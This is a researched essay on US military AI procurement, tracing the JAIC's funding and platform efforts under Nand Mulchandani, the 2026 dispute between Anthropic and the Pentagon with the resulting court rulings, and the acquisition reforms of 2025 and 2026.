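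Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. By the company's undisputed account, he called their concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed in early March. Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

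Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's decision as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This goes further than the evidence, because the department could reject a supplier's limits and keep its own. There is also a serious case for government control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty in operations if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike AI companies, also answer to voters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

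The courts have disagreed. On August 27 the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The risk was the continued use of Claude in the department's information systems by the department or its contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read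 the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and said its history concerned hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree.

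Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits. The California court said the department was free to choose another vendor. The two courts disagree about what else the government may do to a company that insists on such limits. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to its chief technology officer. A presidential memo in June also barred vendors from disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

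So a supplier's main power is to refuse work, and that power is weak when competitors will do the work instead. This counts against Lynch's argument, although Anthropic's two restrictions stayed in its military terms as long as the Pentagon accepted them. Congress could set limits that neither a supplier nor a defense secretary could drop. Gizmodo reported that more than two dozen former defense and intelligence officials, technology policy leaders and academics asked Congress to set such limits on both disputed uses.

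Mulchandani has made no known public comment on the dispute, so his view of it is unknown. He has had opportunities to comment. HumanX listed him for a press conference on policy, security and AI and a roundtable on military AI, both on April 7, 2026, about a month after the designation.

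## Why commercial software is hard to sell to the Pentagon

A company that wants military work, and whose employees do not mind it, can still fail to sell the Pentagon anything. Mulchandani gave his fullest explanation of this in 2023 on Building the Base, a podcast about business and national security co-hosted by Hondo Geurts, who had run acquisition for the Navy. Mulchandani had been at the CIA for nine or ten months, so some of his remarks concern the agency, some the Defense Department and some the government as a whole.

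Mulchandani said that his years as a seller had taught him little about the buyer's position. As a founder, he would bring a customer his product without considering that the customer faced many such sellers ("400 of you coming at me"), each with a different product.

### The barriers Mulchandani describes

Speaking of government in general, Mulchandani said that officials lose interest in a project unless it looks able to grow to a billion dollars, because smaller projects don't seem important enough. Few start-ups have a product that looks like a billion-dollar program when they first offer it. Mulchandani would rather start a project with $500,000 or $1 million and let it grow.

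At the JAIC, he had made nearly the opposite complaint. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Shop Takes A Venture Capital Approach to Funding Tech*, he said the Pentagon's habit was to hear a good idea and "stick a couple million bucks on it, see what happens". If he was right, small sums were too easy to get. Both complaints can be true if money for experiments is plentiful but money to continue them is scarce. In *The Warfighters Pipeline*, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) describe many defense start-ups that make modest progress on research funding but never win a program of record, meaning a program with its own continuing line in the defense budget. Getting continued funding is probably a bigger obstacle for companies than getting initial funding.

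Mulchandani was talking about the CIA when he complained that agencies do not say what they need. "We're not really good about broadcasting our needs, which is terrible", he said. The agency also often did not know which companies to call. It had worked for more than twenty years with In-Q-Tel, a venture firm that understands intelligence work, but he wanted to reach other investors too. He planned to publish the agency's needs at several levels of classification. He doubted that all of them had to be secret, because he thought any three intelligent people setting out to build a spy agency could list the 15 or 20 things it would require.

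Even a company that knows what the military needs may not know who at the Pentagon can pay for it. Chris Lynch described this problem to the Stanford class after he had left the department to run Rebellion Defense. In Blank's paraphrase, Lynch found it surprisingly hard to work out who had a budget, and whoever had one still needed a contracting office to make the purchase. The person asking for more AI was probably not the person with the money.

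Start-ups also tend to promise disruption, which a large organization has good reason to avoid. Mulchandani said that as a customer he wanted stability, security and predictable costs, and did not want new technology to force his staff to retrain every other day. He was describing his position at the CIA, but the same reasoning applies to a military command. He proposed keeping experiments separate from operations, as a rocket company keeps its customers' satellites away from the pad where it blows up test engines. A product can move into operations once it works reliably. Removing this barrier entirely may not be wise, because a unit in combat is right to be wary of software that changed last week.

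Mulchandani spent the most time on integration, which he called a problem for both the Defense Department and the CIA. The ideal start-up makes one standard product, sells it to as many customers as possible and does almost nothing for them afterward. Government systems are too complicated for that. If three products cannot exchange data, somebody has to read one screen and type what it shows into another, which he called swivel-chair integration. He thought this explained why start-ups had been more successful at selling the government drones than software. A soldier can fly a drone without connecting it to anything, but when the soldier spots a target, someone may have to radio the location so that it can go into a separate targeting system.

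He blamed this partly on a belief that military labor is cheap. Recruits on a four-year commitment cannot quit, so their superiors can assign them menial work such as data entry or peeling potatoes.

The complaint about integration is well supported. In its budget request, the Defense Information Systems Agency (2022) said that most military data systems were older than AI and needed special work before they could use it. That passage justified the JAIC's funding, so it is not quite independent of Mulchandani. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also found that the department had difficulty fitting trained AI into weapon systems designed without it.

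### Staged funding at the JAIC

At the JAIC, Mulchandani tried to address the funding problem by copying venture capital. Venture investors seldom hand over all the money at once. They identify what is most likely to make the company fail, fund enough work to find out whether it will, and then decide whether to keep investing.

Defense One described how the JAIC planned to handle requests for help from military services and defense agencies. A mission team would work out which of the customer's data might bear on the problem, and a JAIC product manager would then take charge of the work. The supplier would get about $500,000 to clean up a small sample of the data and test whether an algorithm worked on it, and would go on to the rest of the data only if it proved its method. Meanwhile, the customer had to plan for the product to become a program of record or find another place for it outside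 the JAIC.

The JAIC could run four such trials, and stop the bad ones early, for the couple of million dollars that Mulchandani said the department would put on a single idea. But a trial on a clean sample cannot show how much it will cost to clean the rest of the data, and Mulchandani said that preparing the data "tends to be the problem".

Buying in small increments helps the government more than the company. EnvZone's *The Warfighters Pipeline and the Valley of Death* cites figures from Berkenstock and Chung showing that a typical defense start-up needs about $75 million to build a prototype it can test and another $100 million to $250 million to reach full capability. Software firms can presumably manage on less, but a half-million-dollar order will not persuade investors who expect $30 million to $40 million in yearly revenue by a company's third major funding round. Berkenstock and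 Chung attribute part of the difficulty to start-ups and the government both proceeding in small increments, an approach the JAIC was adopting deliberately.

Mulchandani warned against treating Silicon Valley as a model of success. When too much capital chases too few good ideas, he said, investors end up "funding a lot of junk", and many of the companies fail, though outsiders seldom hear about them. He thought the Pentagon had a similar problem and needed to be more disciplined at the start. He does not mention in the article that one very successful company can repay an investor for a string of failures but does nothing for a military unit that relies on a bankrupt supplier.

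### Project Salus

Project Salus was a pandemic forecasting tool whose bare first version puzzled its military users. The JAIC's method worked well on the project until someone had to take over the product.

Northern Command and the National Guard were supporting the federal response to COVID-19 with systems that could map and allocate resources but could not predict shortages. Government Executive's *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots* (2020) describes how the JAIC's tool, Salus, added those forecasts. The JAIC first tracked masks, ventilators and other medical supplies, then food. It combined public information, such as census data, with retailers' records of what was leaving the shelves, which it obtained through partnerships. Salus could make forecasts for the whole country, a zip code or sometimes a single store. Mulchandani said the JAIC could "pipe"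 the results directly into the systems its users already had.

He hoped Salus would become "the supply and logistics platform for all the services", with each service plugging in its own data. The JAIC also called Salus a prototype for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link its weapons, vehicles and people digitally.

But on May 20, 2020, according to FCW's *Pentagon looks to expand JAIC's supply chain pilot* (2020), the JAIC was still looking for partners to take over Salus and hoped to choose them by June 1. It had built the prototype before finding a long-term owner, although its own method required the customer to plan for one. This was sensible in an emergency, since the pandemic response could not wait for a budget line, but it left the project's future open. The Defense Information Systems Agency's budget document of April 2022 lists many JAIC products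 for that fiscal year, but not Salus. Another office may have adopted it, or it may have ended with the emergency. There is no sign that it became the logistics platform Mulchandani had hoped for.

The JAIC had more success with GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching the department's policy documents. The JAIC announced that the Pentagon's comptroller took ownership of it on February 1, 2022. GAMECHANGER ran on Advana, a data platform developed in the comptroller's office, so that office had been involved during GAMECHANGER's development. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that an early commitment from the customer mattered more than a fast prototype.

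### Shared platforms and open interfaces

Staged funding helps an agency choose a product but does not make the product work with other systems. To fix that, Mulchandani proposed changing how the military designs its systems. He had told the Stanford class that the Pentagon's software was a collection of separate applications, each with its own screen and keyboard, so the department's costs never fell as it built more, the way a software company's do.

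*Software-Defined Warfare*, a 2022 paper by Mulchandani and Shanahan for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, centers on the application programming interface, or API. An API is a documented set of commands that one program can use to request data from another or make it act. Mulchandani and Shanahan proposed wrapping older weapons and sensors in APIs so that they could receive commands and report their location, condition or remaining ammunition. Even a system that could only report its status would be an improvement. At the time, they wrote, the military synchronized data by pulling a hard drive out of an aircraft and shipping it across the country.

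The APIs would connect these systems to a few large platforms, which would collect and clean the data once for everyone. A company with a new application could then write only the part that made it useful. Mulchandani and Shanahan wanted every platform's interfaces to be well documented and "rent free", so that any supplier could build on them without paying. The department would own the interfaces but not the applications, so it could replace a supplier without losing its data.

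A simple example, which is not theirs, shows the appeal of a single platform. Suppose ten systems all need to exchange data. Linking every pair directly takes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 connections, while linking each system to one platform takes ten. Adding an eleventh system would require ten more connections with direct links, but only one more with the platform.

The real saving would be smaller, because not every pair of military systems has anything to exchange, and a connection that must serve every system is harder to design than one between two. All ten systems would also lose contact with one another if the platform failed. Mulchandani and Shanahan warn elsewhere in the paper against single points of failure, so their design would need backups.

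The software would also need somebody to run it. In Blank's paraphrase, Mulchandani told the Stanford class in 2020 that nobody in the department was responsible for running shared application services, and that the JAIC couldn't do it because it was not an operational software organization.

### What a start-up would give up

On Building the Base, Mulchandani urged start-ups to make their products modular and let customers control them through an API. Geurts said this was almost the opposite of the usual advice to build a "moat", a barrier that stops competitors from taking a company's customers. He suggested, and Mulchandani agreed, that having no moat would become the competitive advantage in this market.

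A product that connects easily may win the first sale over one that does not. Once every product connects easily, though, the customer can replace any of them, and investors may pay less for a company whose customers can leave at any time. Mulchandani was also counting on investors to fund five competing versions of a product so that the government could buy the winner. This is an excellent deal for the government, but companies have to think the competition is worth entering even though four of the five will lose.

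The objection has limits, because under the plan in *Software-Defined Warfare* a start-up keeps its application, including whatever makes its algorithm better than its competitors'. It gives up only control of the customer's data. A young company might accept that in exchange for access to data that its larger rivals now control.

Open interfaces would still leave established contractors with their personal relationships, which Lynch told the Stanford class are also a moat. He said people at these firms know everyone in the department, often because they used to hold the same jobs. If only the technical barriers fall, these firms could gain the most.

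How much independence the government can buy this way is a separate question. An article in War on the Rocks argued that every technical choice brings some lock-in, including open-source software and systems the government builds itself. It recommended considering how long a switch would take, since two days is very different from two decades. Switching time seems a better test of a platform than whether its interfaces are formally open.

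### The Joint Common Foundation

The JAIC's own shared platform was the Joint Common Foundation. Mulchandani imagined a small team at a remote base opening a secure laptop and writing a thirty-line Python program that used mapping, logistics or targeting services from across the department. The team would use the program for a month and then throw it away.

In August 2020 the Defense Information Systems Agency gave Deloitte Consulting an order worth an estimated $106 million to design and build it. The order covered one year, worth about $31 million, and three optional years. The agency received four bids, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Only firms already on an existing contract with several suppliers could compete. The government agreed to reimburse Deloitte's costs and add a fixed fee. In 2021 the firm billed for about 184,000 hours, the work of some 89 full-time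 people. Consulting firms are used to such terms, but the terms do not suit a company that wants to write a product once and sell it many times.

Deloitte was the lead integrator, and Mulchandani had told VentureBeat that the Foundation would bring in the best AI tools available, so the order does not mean the JAIC chose consultants' software over that of start-ups. Like Booz Allen's contract for combat AI, the order let smaller companies take part under a large one. But it also put a large contractor between those companies and the customer whose needs they had to learn.

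The order ended in November 2022, 21 months before its last possible date, after the government had committed $58.4 million. In January 2023, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), officials reported that they had merged key parts of the Foundation into Advana. In September 2025 the department confirmed that it had stopped supporting the Foundation, saying that people across the department had adopted other tools that met the same needs. GAO accepted this.

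The JAIC no longer existed by then. In February 2022 the Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over the center's authorities and resources, as Martell (2024), who led the new office, told Congress. The Foundation had also never been the only platform of its kind. JAIC officials told GAO that it would have to work with a growing number of other AI development platforms in the department, so the common platform had an integration problem too.

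Advana's history is more encouraging for the idea. Defense One (2025) reported that Advana had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and that offices could coordinate much better as more of them joined. Troops used it to track munitions on their way to Ukraine. This growth strained the system so badly that in June 2024 the new office paused development to strengthen it, and decided to split it in two. The Department of Defense also said it was replacing Advana's single-supplier contract with one open to many vendors. It announced an app store for front-line software that would include outside companies' programs, which is close to what Mulchandani and Shanahan had proposed.

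The office responsible for this work has since shrunk. DefenseScoop reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left and that, according to fiscal 2026 budget documents, the office's chief technology officer organization no longer existed.

### Buying authority, Tradewinds and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The JAIC had to place the Foundation order through another agency because it had no authority of its own to buy. In October 2020, *Nand Mulchandani on JAIC’s Acquisition Approach, Joint Warfighting Initiative* (Edwards, 2020) reported that Congress was working on a bill to give it that authority. Congress did so in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, but capped the JAIC's spending on new contracts at $75 million a year. The center had only about a year to use the authority before its successor took over.

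Edwards was summarizing an interview with National Defense magazine in which Mulchandani also discussed Project Tradewinds. The project was meant to let small businesses deal with the JAIC "in a very low overhead way", and it outlived the center. GAO reported in 2023 that the JAIC's successor office ran an AI marketplace called Tradewind to speed up purchases, with advice on negotiating rights to data and intellectual property. The department as a whole still had no guidance on buying AI. Tradewind could help a company get a contract faster, but the company still had to connect its product to older systems and find a customer with money for the following year.

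Complaints like Mulchandani's were still current in 2025. In *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report*, McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025) adopted the phrase "software-defined warfare", which he and Shanahan had used. Mark Esper, who had been defense secretary while Mulchandani was acting director of the JAIC, co-chaired the commission. The Atlantic Council's summary of the report, *Software-defined warfare*, described US defense institutions as "not built to adopt these innovations quickly".

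That same month Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the Software Acquisition Pathway the department's preferred route for software. The pathway's rules allow software to keep changing after delivery. In August, according to Defense News' *Taking down JCIDS is the right move* (2025), he and his deputy abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the process for approving what the services said they needed. In November he put related programs under portfolio acquisition executives, who have more freedom to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another. Congress added its own reforms in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

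These measures have done the most to relax the requirement that a project be large and fully specified from the start. An official can now begin with a small piece of software and revise it, as Mulchandani wanted, without first taking it through the old joint process. Turning a trial into a program of record is harder, because someone must still find continuing money in a budget that Congress approves. Freer rules may even make this harder for a while if they produce more trials than the department can afford to continue.

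The reforms can encourage open interfaces in new systems, but engineers will still have to connect the old systems. The reforms also can't make a cautious commander want disruption. They don't cover the CIA's reluctance to say what it needs, because Hegseth's orders apply only to the Defense Department.
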